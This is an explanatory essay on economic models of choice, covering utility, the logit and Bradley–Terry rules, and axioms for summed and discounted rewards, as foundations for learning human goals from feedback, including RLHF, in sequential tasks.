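# Economic models of choice as a basis for learning human goals from feedback in sequential tasks

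## Utility, choice and sequential tasks

In machine learning, learning human goals from feedback means inferring what people want from what they choose, then training a machine to pursue it. Engineers need such methods when they cannot write the goal down as a formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats two examples from earlier work, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can tell a good scrambled egg from a bad one, but hardly anyone could put the difference into numbers. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Crowdworkers pick the better of two texts, and developers train a "reward model" to score texts in line with those picks, then train the chatbot to produce text that scores well (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick,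 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*).

These data record people's choices, not their goals. A person who picks the left-hand text may like its content or its tone, may find the two texts nearly equal, or may have clicked on the wrong one. To infer goals from choices, an algorithm needs a choice model (often called a "preference model" in machine-learning papers), which gives the probability of each choice given what the person values. If the model misdescribes how people choose, more data will not correct the error. The algorithm will converge, with increasing statistical confidence, on whichever goal best fits the choices under that model.

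Economists have long inferred people's goals from their choices, though they studied commuters and shoppers rather than crowdworkers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts two research cultures. Econometricians put most of their effort into estimating people's objectives, then derive the best course of action from those estimates. Reinforcement-learning engineers usually start from a known objective and ask how to compute and carry out a good course of action. Learning from feedback adds the estimation of people's objectives to the engineers' problem, which is why most of its choice models come from economics or from the mathematical psychology that economists borrowed.

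### Utility

A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 300, 2 and −7. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, lecture notes on how economists model preferences, gives two conditions for such scores to exist: Ana can compare any two options, and her preferences do not form a cycle. These conditions are enough when the number of options is finite, but goals that extend over time need further axioms.

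Ordinal utility functions only rank options, while cardinal ones also measure how large the differences between them are. The early utilitarians treated utility as cardinal, and in 1881 Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would measure a person's pleasure from moment to moment. McFadden (2013) describes in *The New Science of Pleasure* how later economists abandoned this view. By the 1930s and 1940s, in the work of John Hicks and Paul Samuelson, utility had become an ordinal index used to explain what people bought.

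An ordinal index is enough to predict which drink Ana takes, but not which gamble she takes. Suppose she maximises expected utility, and tea scores 2, coffee 1 and water 0. A 30% chance of tea, with water otherwise, is worth 0.6 to her, so she takes a sure coffee instead. If tea scores 10, the ranking is the same, but the gamble is worth 3 and she takes it. Her choices among gambles therefore show how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as their order. Sequential tasks also require more than a ranking, because an algorithm adds up rewards over many steps and averages them over chance events. Changing the scores can change which total or average is higher, even when the ranking of individual outcomes stays the same.

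Some social scientists doubt that people have preferences to measure. Lambert and colleagues list among the assumptions behind RLHF that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified. They cite behavioural economists who treat "preference" as a methodological tool that stands in for psychological dispositions, norms, duties and legal constraints. Such a stand-in may still predict choices well, which is enough for many purposes in econometrics. Letting a machine act on the inferred goal in situations that the person never judged requires more than predicting choices.

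### What people do and what they say

Economists infer revealed preferences from what people do and stated preferences from how they answer questions. A commuter reveals a preference by taking the train every morning and states one by ticking "train" on a questionnaire. According to Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, real choices tend to be more accurate because people may not respond well to hypothetical ones, but real choices may not cover the options of interest. McFadden, for example, had to forecast demand for the Bay Area's rapid transit system before it was built, when there were no riders to observe.

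A crowdworker who compares two texts gives a stated preference, a kind of evidence that economists distrusted for decades. When the psychologist Leon Thurstone presented the first such experiment on consumer demand to the Econometric Society in 1932, audience members pointed out that hypothetical choices differ from real ones. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman dismissed the method ten years later, partly for the same reason. McFadden, drawing on much market research, judges it less harshly. He finds that stated choices predict behaviour best when people choose among a few realistic, fairly familiar and fully described products, ideally with some chance of receiving what they pick. They predict less well when people rate products on a scale or judge unfamiliar ones. By that standard, the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF are easier to trust than numerical ratings. But raters do not have to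 live with what they choose, and they often judge unfamiliar things.

### The logit rule

Choices of either kind are inconsistent. If Ana chooses A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, a utility function alone cannot explain both choices. In a random utility model, a person picks the option i with the largest v(i) + e(i), where v(i) is the option's utility and e(i) is a random term that the observer cannot see.

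The chance of each choice then depends on how the random terms are distributed. The usual assumption is that they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose that option i draws x. Option j loses to it if j's own draw falls below x + v(i) − v(j), which has probability exp(−exp(−(x + v(i) − v(j)))). Because the draws are independent, the chance that every rival loses is the product of these terms. Average that product over all values of x, with the Gumbel density exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)) as the weight, and substitute t = exp(−x). What remains is the integral of exp(−tS) from zero to infinity, where S is the sum of exp(v(j) − v(i)) over all options, i included. The integral equals 1/S, which rearranges to the logit rule:

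P(i) = exp(v(i)) / [exp(v(1)) + exp(v(2)) + … + exp(v(J))]

Choice probabilities are proportional to the exponential of each option's score. Machine-learning researchers know the rule as softmax or Boltzmann choice. With two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B))))

Ana picks A half the time if the utilities are equal, 73% of the time if A's is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

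Thurstone published a probabilistic model of comparison in 1927, with normally distributed noise. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave the two-option logit formula in 1952, and the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the general rule in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities. Daniel McFadden tied it to utility maximisation in 1974. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and Jacob Marschak to devise a practical way of estimating such models. A Stanford University textbook on machine learning from preferences still builds on all four contributions. According to *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), McFadden also proved a converse, that the logit formula implies that the unobserved part of utility follows the extreme-value distribution, of which the Gumbel is the form used here. A developer who reads the formula as a random utility model therefore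 also assumes this distribution for the noise, whether or not they realise it.

The noise in these models has several interpretations. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to their Nobel prize, contrasts two of them. Psychologists treat individual choice as itself random, whereas McFadden assumes that consumers know exactly what they want and that the randomness reflects the analyst's ignorance of their tastes and of the options' qualities. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds a third, in which the noise reflects a limited capacity to process information. The formula can be the same under all three, but the practical implications differ. If 27% of raters picked B because they misread the question, the machine should always produce A, but if they picked B because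 they like it better, always producing A would give about a quarter of users the option they like less.

### What choice probabilities leave open

The logit rule depends only on differences in utility. If two options have utilities of 1 and 0, the first is chosen 73% of the time, and the same is true if they have utilities of 101 and 100. Ana's choices therefore cannot show whether she likes both options or merely dislikes one less than the other, however many are observed.

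The size of the noise causes a similar difficulty. If s is the noise scale, the exponent in the two-option formula becomes the utility gap divided by s. A gap of 2 with s = 1 gives 88%, and so does a gap of 20 with s = 10. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, shows that the data determine only the combination of the gap and the scale, so analysts commonly fix the scale at 1. He adds that the scale still exists even though the data cannot determine it. As the noise grows without limit, all options become equally likely, and as it shrinks to zero, the person always picks the best option.

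The scale of utility matters little for one person, since multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten does not change what is best for her. It matters a good deal when comparing two people. If Ana picks A over B 88% of the time and Ben does so 73% of the time, Ana may care twice as much as Ben about the difference, or she may pay closer attention. Their choices between A and B fit both explanations equally well.

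Choice frequencies can supply the gap sizes that an ordinal index lacks, but those sizes depend on the assumed noise. The gap behind an 88% choice is 2 times the gap behind a 73% choice under Gumbel noise and 1.9 times under Thurstone's normal noise, which is a negligible difference. For a 99% choice, the multiples are 4.6 and 3.8. The assumption matters most for near-unanimous choices, where there are also the fewest dissenting answers to check it against.

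### Tasks with many steps

In a sequential task, an action changes what the person can do next, so its worth depends on what follows. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the sum of these numbers over time represents the goal. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the return is the discounted sum of rewards over a sequence of states and actions.

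Ana moves through a grid of four rows and four columns, one cell up, down, left or right at each step. Every step has a reward of −1 until she reaches the goal in the top right-hand corner, where the task ends. A move into the outer wall also has a reward of −1 and leaves her where she was. The discount factor is 1, so delay by itself does not shrink a reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) opens with a task that has the same reward.

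The state value is the total reward that Ana can expect from a state onward. It depends on her policy, and under the best policy it is minus the number of steps to the goal:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (top) | −3 | −2 | −1 | goal |
| Row 2 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Row 4 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 |

An algorithm can fill in this table backwards from the goal. A cell beside the goal is worth −1. A cell two steps away is worth −2, which is −1 for the step plus −1 for the cell it leads to, and so on outwards. The Bellman equation is the general form of this reasoning. Under the best policy, the value of a state is the highest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted expected value of the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cell four steps from the goal would be worth −3.44 instead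 of −4. A policy of walking into the left-hand wall forever would be worth −10, whereas its losses would grow without limit if there were no discounting.

The action value is the total reward Ana can expect if she takes a particular action now and follows the best policy afterwards. In row 3, column 2, the state value is −4. Moving right or up gives a reward of −1 and leads to a cell worth −3, so its action value is −4. Moving left or down gives the same reward but leads to a cell worth −5, so its action value is −6. The advantage is the action value minus the state value. It is 0 for moving right or up and −2 for moving left or down, because a detour adds one step and undoing it adds another.

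McFadden distinguishes instant utility, the well-being of a moment, from decision utility, which is the desirability of a choice including its effect on future options. In a sequential task, the reward is the instant utility and the action value is the decision utility. People's choices give direct evidence about decision utility, so an algorithm needs a further inference step to learn the reward function.

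### Fitting rewards to choices

The usual method is maximum likelihood. The analyst writes down a reward function with adjustable parameters, uses the choice model to compute the probability of each choice people made, and looks for the parameter values that maximize the product of these probabilities. If people choose between A and one alternative 100 times and pick A 73 times, the estimated utility gap is ln(73/27), or 0.99, because the model predicts a 73% chance of choosing A at that gap.

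When there are many parameters, a computer has to search for the best values. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm of the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the observed choices, which machine-learning researchers call the cross-entropy loss. Each comparison pushes the chosen option's score up and the rejected option's score down, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the rejected option. A choice that the model had put at 95% therefore has little effect, while one that it had put at 5% has nineteen times as much. For chatbots, the adjustable function is itself a language model. Developers replace the final output layer of a pretrained model with a layer that produces a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes.

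The choices come from two sources. In one, a person performs the task, and every step is a choice among the available actions. Here the action values can serve as the utilities in the logit rule. Suppose that an analyst does not know Ana's cost per step, c, and sees her leave row 3, column 2 a hundred times, 88 of them by a good move. The gap in action value between good and bad moves is 2c, so the predicted share of good moves is 1 / (1 + exp(−2c)), and 88% implies a c of about 1. (The calculation supposes that Ana plans as if she will make no slips later on, and it measures c in units of the noise.)

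The model needs noise because the best policy in an MDP generally picks one action in each state with certainty, as Rawat and Rust point out. Without noise, the model could not explain why people in the same state act differently. Rawat and Rust also show that the logarithm of the ratio of two action probabilities equals the difference between the two action values, divided by the scale of the noise. Actions therefore reveal only differences in action value, and recovering rewards from these differences requires the transition probabilities, the discount factor and some further restriction on the rewards.

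The other source is comparisons of segments. A segment is a short stretch of states and actions, and the person watches two of them and picks the better. The options in the logit rule are now whole segments, and the utility a person attaches to a segment is much less obvious. Suppose both segments start in row 3, column 2. In the first, the traveller goes right twice and ends two steps from the goal. In the second, she goes left and then down, and ends six steps away. The rewards in each segment add up to −2. If people judge by that sum alone, the logit rule predicts an even split whatever the penalty for a step, so answers about this pair give no information about that penalty. If people also weigh where the segments end, or how good the moves were, most will pick the first, and the same answers become informative. Knox and colleagues call the loss "under-specified" until someone states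 how the probability of preferring a segment depends on the rewards.

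## When preferences over sequences can be written as summed rewards

The main models of how people judge sequences of actions assume that some reward function, added up over the steps, represents what the person wants. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the general claim the reward hypothesis. In Richard Sutton's formulation, all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which preferences satisfy the hypothesis, rather than affirming or rejecting it outright.

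The question matters because a fitting algorithm returns a reward function even when no suitable one exists, and that function may misdirect a machine in situations the data did not cover.

### Preferences over lotteries

The usual starting point is four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes.

| Axiom | Requirement | A preference it forbids |
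|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ana prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them | Finding a career in music neither better than, worse than nor equal to one in medicine |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Tea over coffee, coffee over water, water over tea |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged | An apple over a banana, but "banana on heads, chocolate on tails" over "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" |
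| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing to cross the road for a coffee, however tiny the chance of a fatal accident |

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them and gives each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. That function is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. The proof constructs the function. In Ana's case, it assigns a utility of 1 to her favorite drink, tea, and 0 to her least favorite, water. By continuity, she is indifferent between coffee and some gamble between tea and water. If that gamble has a 60% chance of tea, coffee has a utility of 0.6. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a version of the proof that a computer can check.

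Independence has historically drawn the most suspicion. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it by imagining that the coin has landed but nobody has looked. On tails Ana gets chocolate whatever she chose, so her choice matters only on heads, where she prefers the apple. Completeness seems to me no easier to accept for large goals, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude goals that are incomparable or have no common measure.

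People often break these axioms in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it, so irrational behaviour does not refute the hypothesis. This reply helps less in reward learning, which uses behaviour as evidence of the goal.

### Why the theorem stops at whole histories

In a sequential task, the outcomes are whole histories of states and actions. The theorem gives each history a utility but does not relate that utility to the history's parts.

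Suppose Ana has two days in a city and spends each at the museum or the beach. She likes variety, so a trip with one day at each, in either order, has a utility of 10, and a trip with both days at the same place has a utility of 0. These utilities satisfy all four axioms, but no daily rewards add up to them, even if the rewards differ between the first day and the second. Together, the two mixed trips include each place once on the first day and once on the second, and so do the two uniform trips. If utilities were sums of daily rewards, both pairs of trips would have the same total utility, but their totals are 20 and 0.

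Bowling and colleagues note that one can always define the reward of a step as the change in utility from adding it to the history so far. These changes sum to the utility of the whole sequence. Ana's second museum day would then earn 0 after the museum and 10 after the beach. Such rewards make the reward hypothesis trivially true, but the algorithm must store the whole history. In the four-by-four grid, there are about a million sequences of ten moves from a single cell, but only 60 combinations of a cell and a move. The usual Bellman equation needs a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

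### Koopmans and stationarity

Economists had studied a simpler version of this problem, without randomness. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) credits Tjalling Koopmans with the first axiomatic account of discounted utility, in 1960. Koopmans assumed stationarity, meaning that preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates. He also assumed impatience, a preference for getting rewards sooner. According to Rawat, these axioms imply exponential discounting with a single factor between 0 and 1.

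Stationarity rules out a common kind of preference reversal. Ana prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but when day 100 arrives she takes the $100 instead of waiting a day for the $110. If she values money in proportion to its amount, her first choice implies that a day's delay multiplies the money's value by more than 100/110, or about 0.909, and her second implies a multiplier below that. Under exponential discounting, the multiplier is the same for every pair of neighbouring days, so she could not make both choices.

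Relaxing the stationarity axiom does not always widen the choice of discount functions much. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) allows larger departures from stationarity for dates closer to the present. For discount factors that fall steadily towards zero, the relaxed axiom still implies exactly exponential discounting.

Most results in this tradition assume that outcomes are known with certainty, as Pitis observes, and some also assume that periods do not interact, which would exclude Ana's taste for variety. Engineers often discount for another reason. Rawat explains that a discount factor below 1 makes standard algorithms converge, so engineers treat the factor as a setting to tune. If that setting differs from the person's own discounting, the fitted rewards have to be adjusted to make up for the difference.

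### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh bring chance and time together by adding conditions to the four axioms. Their memorylessness axiom requires that the past make no difference to the ranking of futures. If L and M are lotteries over what happens next, and τ is any history leading to the state where they begin, then

τ followed by L is at least as good as τ followed by M if and only if L is at least as good as M.

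If Ana prefers pasta to rice for dinner, summed rewards can represent her preferences only if she still prefers pasta after eating it for lunch, or if the description of her current state includes lunch.

The form of the utility function follows in two moves. Take a single step t. By memorylessness, Ana ranks the futures after t just as she would rank them without it. By the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two expected-utility functions with the same ranking differ only by a positive factor and a constant. For any continuation τ, therefore,

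u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ)

We now need two numbers for each step, rather than one for each history. The reward r(t) is what the step adds, and the multiplier m(t) scales everything that follows.

An ordinary sum of rewards has no such multiplier. Suppose that sunshine is worth 4 more than rain to Ana if she travels by train, and 8 more if she has hired a convertible. She prefers sunshine either way, so her preferences are memoryless, but hiring the car has doubled the stakes. The additivity axiom forbids this. It requires that changing the past in one branch of a lottery leave the preference intact, even when the other branches differ:

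p(τ₁, then L) + (1 − p)N is at least as good as p(τ₁, then M) + (1 − p)K if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁.

A coin flip will decide whether Ana takes a trip or spends the evening at home. Before the flip, she can choose either sunshine on the trip or a free dinner, worth 6, at home. She chooses the sunshine if the trip is by convertible and the dinner if it is by train. Additivity rules out this switch, so m(t) must equal 1 at every step and utility becomes a plain sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh handle discounting separately, as a chance that the task ends, so a discount factor of 0.9 becomes a 10% chance of stopping after each step.

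A still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, makes only the start and end states count. Chess and tennis are suggested examples of such goals, unlike figure skating, where the manner of the performance matters. Ana's goal in the grid violates this axiom, because a two-step detour makes her path worse even though it returns her to the same cell.

### One axiom for sums and discounts

Bowling and colleagues replace these conditions with an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. For each step t there must be a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that Ana is indifferent between the following two lotteries for all futures A and B:

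- t then A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t then B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

Written in utilities, the condition is

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting t in front shrinks the gap between any two futures by the same factor. Stating this with lotteries avoids assuming any utilities.

Let A be a concert, B the laundry and t an hour's wait. Ana compares two gambles, each with a 50% chance of waiting. The first gives her either "wait, then concert" or "laundry now", and the second gives her either "wait, then laundry" or "concert now". If γ(t) = 1, she does not care which activity the wait delays, so she is indifferent between the gambles. If γ(t) = 0.9, she prefers the second, which delays the laundry, and becomes indifferent when the chance of waiting is 52.6% in both.

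The axiom rules out delays whose effect depends on what comes after them. Suppose that an idle week has no value in itself, and that Ana would rather have both a treat and a dentist's appointment now than after the week. Her preference about the treat requires the week's factor γ to be below 1. Her preference about the appointment requires γ to be above 1, since only then does a delay make the appointment worse, so no single γ fits both preferences.

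Preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a step-dependent discount factor represent them. The reward is unique up to scale. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in the proof language Lean and give an algorithm that builds the rewards from preferences over lotteries of one-step and two-step histories. The algorithm needs precise indifference points, which pairwise choices between texts or segments do not supply. The axiom involving γ is equivalent to additivity when γ = 1 throughout, and allowing any positive γ gives memorylessness.

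The theorem also depends on how preferences over histories determine preferences over policies. Bowling and colleagues assume that Ana prefers one policy to another if, from some point onwards, she always prefers the histories it has produced. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this assumption natural but one of several possible choices. In their view, a reward of 7 has no meaning until such assumptions connect it to a preference.

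### Discount factors that vary by state

Pitis derives a similar formula but starts from preferences over different objects, which he calls prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy, so it includes all the chance events that may follow. Besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, he requires that a policy's instructions for situations that never arise make no difference, and that the far future eventually become negligible. His main addition is dynamic consistency, which requires today's ranking of plans for tomorrow to agree with tomorrow's ranking. Under this axiom, Ana cannot prefer on Sunday night to run on Monday morning and then, when morning comes, prefer to stay in bed.

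These axioms yield a Bellman equation in which the discount factor may depend on the state and action, and may exceed 1 for some of them if there is discounting in the long run. They do not yield a fixed discount factor. Pitis's counterexample involves a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down a level but never climb back. Walking forever has a utility of 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path.

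Suppose that starting on the middle path and jumping down is worth 80 after one step and 70 after two. The equivalent plans from the high path, which descend by way of the middle path, are worth 70 and 60. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra step on the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so walking there forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The extra step on the high path has a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so walking there forever is worth −30. Pitis reports the same two values. They wrongly rank the middle path above the high one, and given these plan values, any other fixed discount factor also puts the middle path 10 ahead.

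Separate discount factors for the two paths solve the problem. Suppose a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5. The two paths are then worth 0 and 50, and the plans that jump down keep their values.

A fixed discount factor does less harm when the goal is only to find the best plan. Pitis proves that for any discount factor below 1, there is an MDP that has the right optimal policy and gives it the right value. However, that MDP may still reverse the ranking of inferior plans. This is a serious defect for learning from feedback, because raters often compare two flawed attempts.

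Pitis also doubts that histories that record only what happened are suitable things to rank. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and arrives safely, a rater may judge the safe arrival or the risk. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) addresses this by including what would have happened in the description of the outcome. Preferences over these descriptions can then satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the learner must know or guess which alternatives the rater had in mind.

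Random choice can also conflict with independence. One way to derive the logit rule gives a person a bonus for randomising between actions, but under independence a coin toss between two actions is worth the average of their values, so it can never be better than both. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) removes the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the person's own randomising. The conflict doesn't arise in McFadden's reading of the logit rule, where choices only look random because the observer doesn't know everything that affects them.

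### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a task directly, for example as a set of acceptable policies, and look for a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies best. Some tasks have no such reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is only the current position. The four acceptable policies are always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down, but no Markov reward ranks all four above every policy that mixes directions.

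Another of their examples, like Ana's city break, requires choosing each of two actions in exactly one of two states. If museum-then-beach and beach-then-museum both have the highest possible total, the two uniform trips must have the same combined total as those two. Neither uniform trip can exceed the maximum, so both must reach it, and the reward cannot rule them out. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their temporal axiom. They give a different explanation for a further counterexample, in which the task prescribes an action in a state that the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so on their account nobody has grounds to prefer either.

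Abel and colleagues tested how often a task has no suitable reward by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor sample of what people want, so these shares do not apply to human goals. A reward can express any single policy that fixes one action for each state, except for what the policy prescribes in states the agent never reaches. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct such a reward by giving +1 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it. This construction requires knowing the policy already, so it is little help to someone who wants to learn a goal in order to find the right policy.

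Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given environment or shows that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward function that fits a person's goal perfectly in the environment where the data was collected may therefore be wrong in a new one, even with the same states and actions.

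Limits on average risk are a more ordinary case. Ana wants the fastest way to work whose chance of an accident is at most 1 in 1,000. A bicycle takes 20 minutes at a risk of 0.5 in 1,000, and a motorbike takes 10 minutes at 1.5 in 1,000, so she cycles. If a coin flip decides whether she works from home, the overall risks halve, both plans fall within the limit, and she switches to the motorbike. This violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can also violate continuity.

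Their example of aversion to variance violates the temporal axiom instead. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a further 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1. If the agent subtracts more than 2 from the average total for each unit of variance, the second policy is better, but to follow it the agent has to remember what it received.

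### Two goals with different discount factors

Even goals that each have a Markov reward may lack a joint one. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with work and play. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a factor of 0.9. Ana gives the two goals equal weight and adds up their totals:

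| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same table and plays again. She keeps putting off work for one more day and ends up with the worst plan of the four.

No single reward function and discount factor can represent her totals. From today's perspective, playing today is better than working today (0.5 against 0.3), but working tomorrow is better than playing tomorrow (0.27 against 0.25). With one reward function and discount factor γ, the advantage of play over work on day t would be γᵗ times a fixed difference, so its sign could never change.

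Her weights have to change instead. After five steps, the discount is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 on work and 0.5⁵ = 0.031 on play, so weights that started equal are now about 19 to 1 in favour of work. If Ana uses the updated weights, she keeps to her plan. After one day of play, they are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68.

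The general theorem assumes that the combined preference obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and is indifferent whenever all the separate goals are. By John Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the separate goals' values, with fixed weights. Pitis applies the Bellman equation to both sides of this equality and finds that the combined discount factor must equal that of every separate goal, in each state and for each action. Goals that share the same discounting can meet this condition, but goals that discount differently cannot, even if the combined factor varies by state.

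### Adding history to the state

The standard reply to all these examples is to put the relevant history into the state. A Markov reward can favour variety if Ana's state includes where she spent yesterday, and it can represent her plan if the state includes her current weights on work and play. Pitis needs to add only one number per goal, which is multiplied at each step by that goal's discount factor and divided by the combined discount factor.

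Under this repair, the weights on day 0 govern all later days, and whether they should is an open question of value. After twenty steps, work outweighs play by more than 100,000 to 1, whatever Ana wants by then. Pitis suggests letting the weights drift back towards her current ones, though this gives up some dynamic consistency.

Adding memory to the state requires few extra states only if the designer already knows what to remember. Storing the full history always works if the person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. In the grid, there are about a trillion sequences of twenty moves. If each has its own state, a judgement about one sequence gives no information about the others without a further assumption about which sequences are alike.

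Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest adequate memory from the preferences. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, each plan they share is equally good after either one, and they remain equivalent after any further step. In the city break example, the memory only has to record where Ana spent the first day. Under additional conditions, a Bellman equation holds on the state enlarged with this memory. But the construction assumes that the preferences are known, and a learner still has to infer them.

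*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses that harder problem. A reward machine tracks selected past events and sets the reward accordingly. Inferring one from behaviour is ill-posed because several machines can make the same policy optimal, so the data may also not determine what the machine remembers. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead gives each whole trajectory a value without assuming that it splits into rewards. This accommodates Ana's taste for variety, but it loses the simplification that made per-step rewards attractive.

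## The view that people compare the rewards within each sequence

The simplest theory of how people compare two segments is that they weigh the reward inside each one. A segment's partial return is the sum of its rewards, and the standard model applies the logit rule to the two partial returns, R₁ and R₂:

P(segment 1 over segment 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

Suppose Ana's grid contains a puddle, and stepping in it carries a penalty of 2 on top of the usual penalty of 1 for a step. She compares two three-step segments, one that crosses the puddle and one that stays dry. Their partial returns are −5 and −3 respectively, so the model predicts that she picks the dry segment 88% of the time. Conversely, if she picks the dry segment in 88 of 100 such comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate of the puddle's penalty is about 2.

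The model became standard through Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They liken it to the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They record each answer as two weights, μ₁ and μ₂, which are 1 and 0 for a clear choice and ½ each for a tie. They discard "can't tell" answers. The fitted reward function minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

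loss = −Σ [μ₁ · log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ · log P(2 over 1)]

The formula has no discount factor, so it treats the person as indifferent to when something happens within a segment. Christiano and colleagues also assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. Without this adjustment, a reward gap of 10 would imply about one wrong answer in 22,000, so a single mistaken answer on an easy pair could distort the fitted rewards.

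### From comparisons to a trained policy

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011. Christiano and colleagues extended it to deep neural networks, with three processes running at the same time:

1. A policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the current reward network predicts.
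2. The system selects pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person compares them.
3. The system refits the reward network to the answers, which changes what the policy is trying to maximise.

To choose informative pairs, the system trains three reward networks and looks for clips on which their predictions differ. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

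| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but no progress past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Forward movement on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

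The tasks in the first two rows each took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The last three rows are goals for which no reward function existed, and the researchers gave the feedback for those themselves. At the time, these were by far the most complex behaviours anyone had trained from human feedback.

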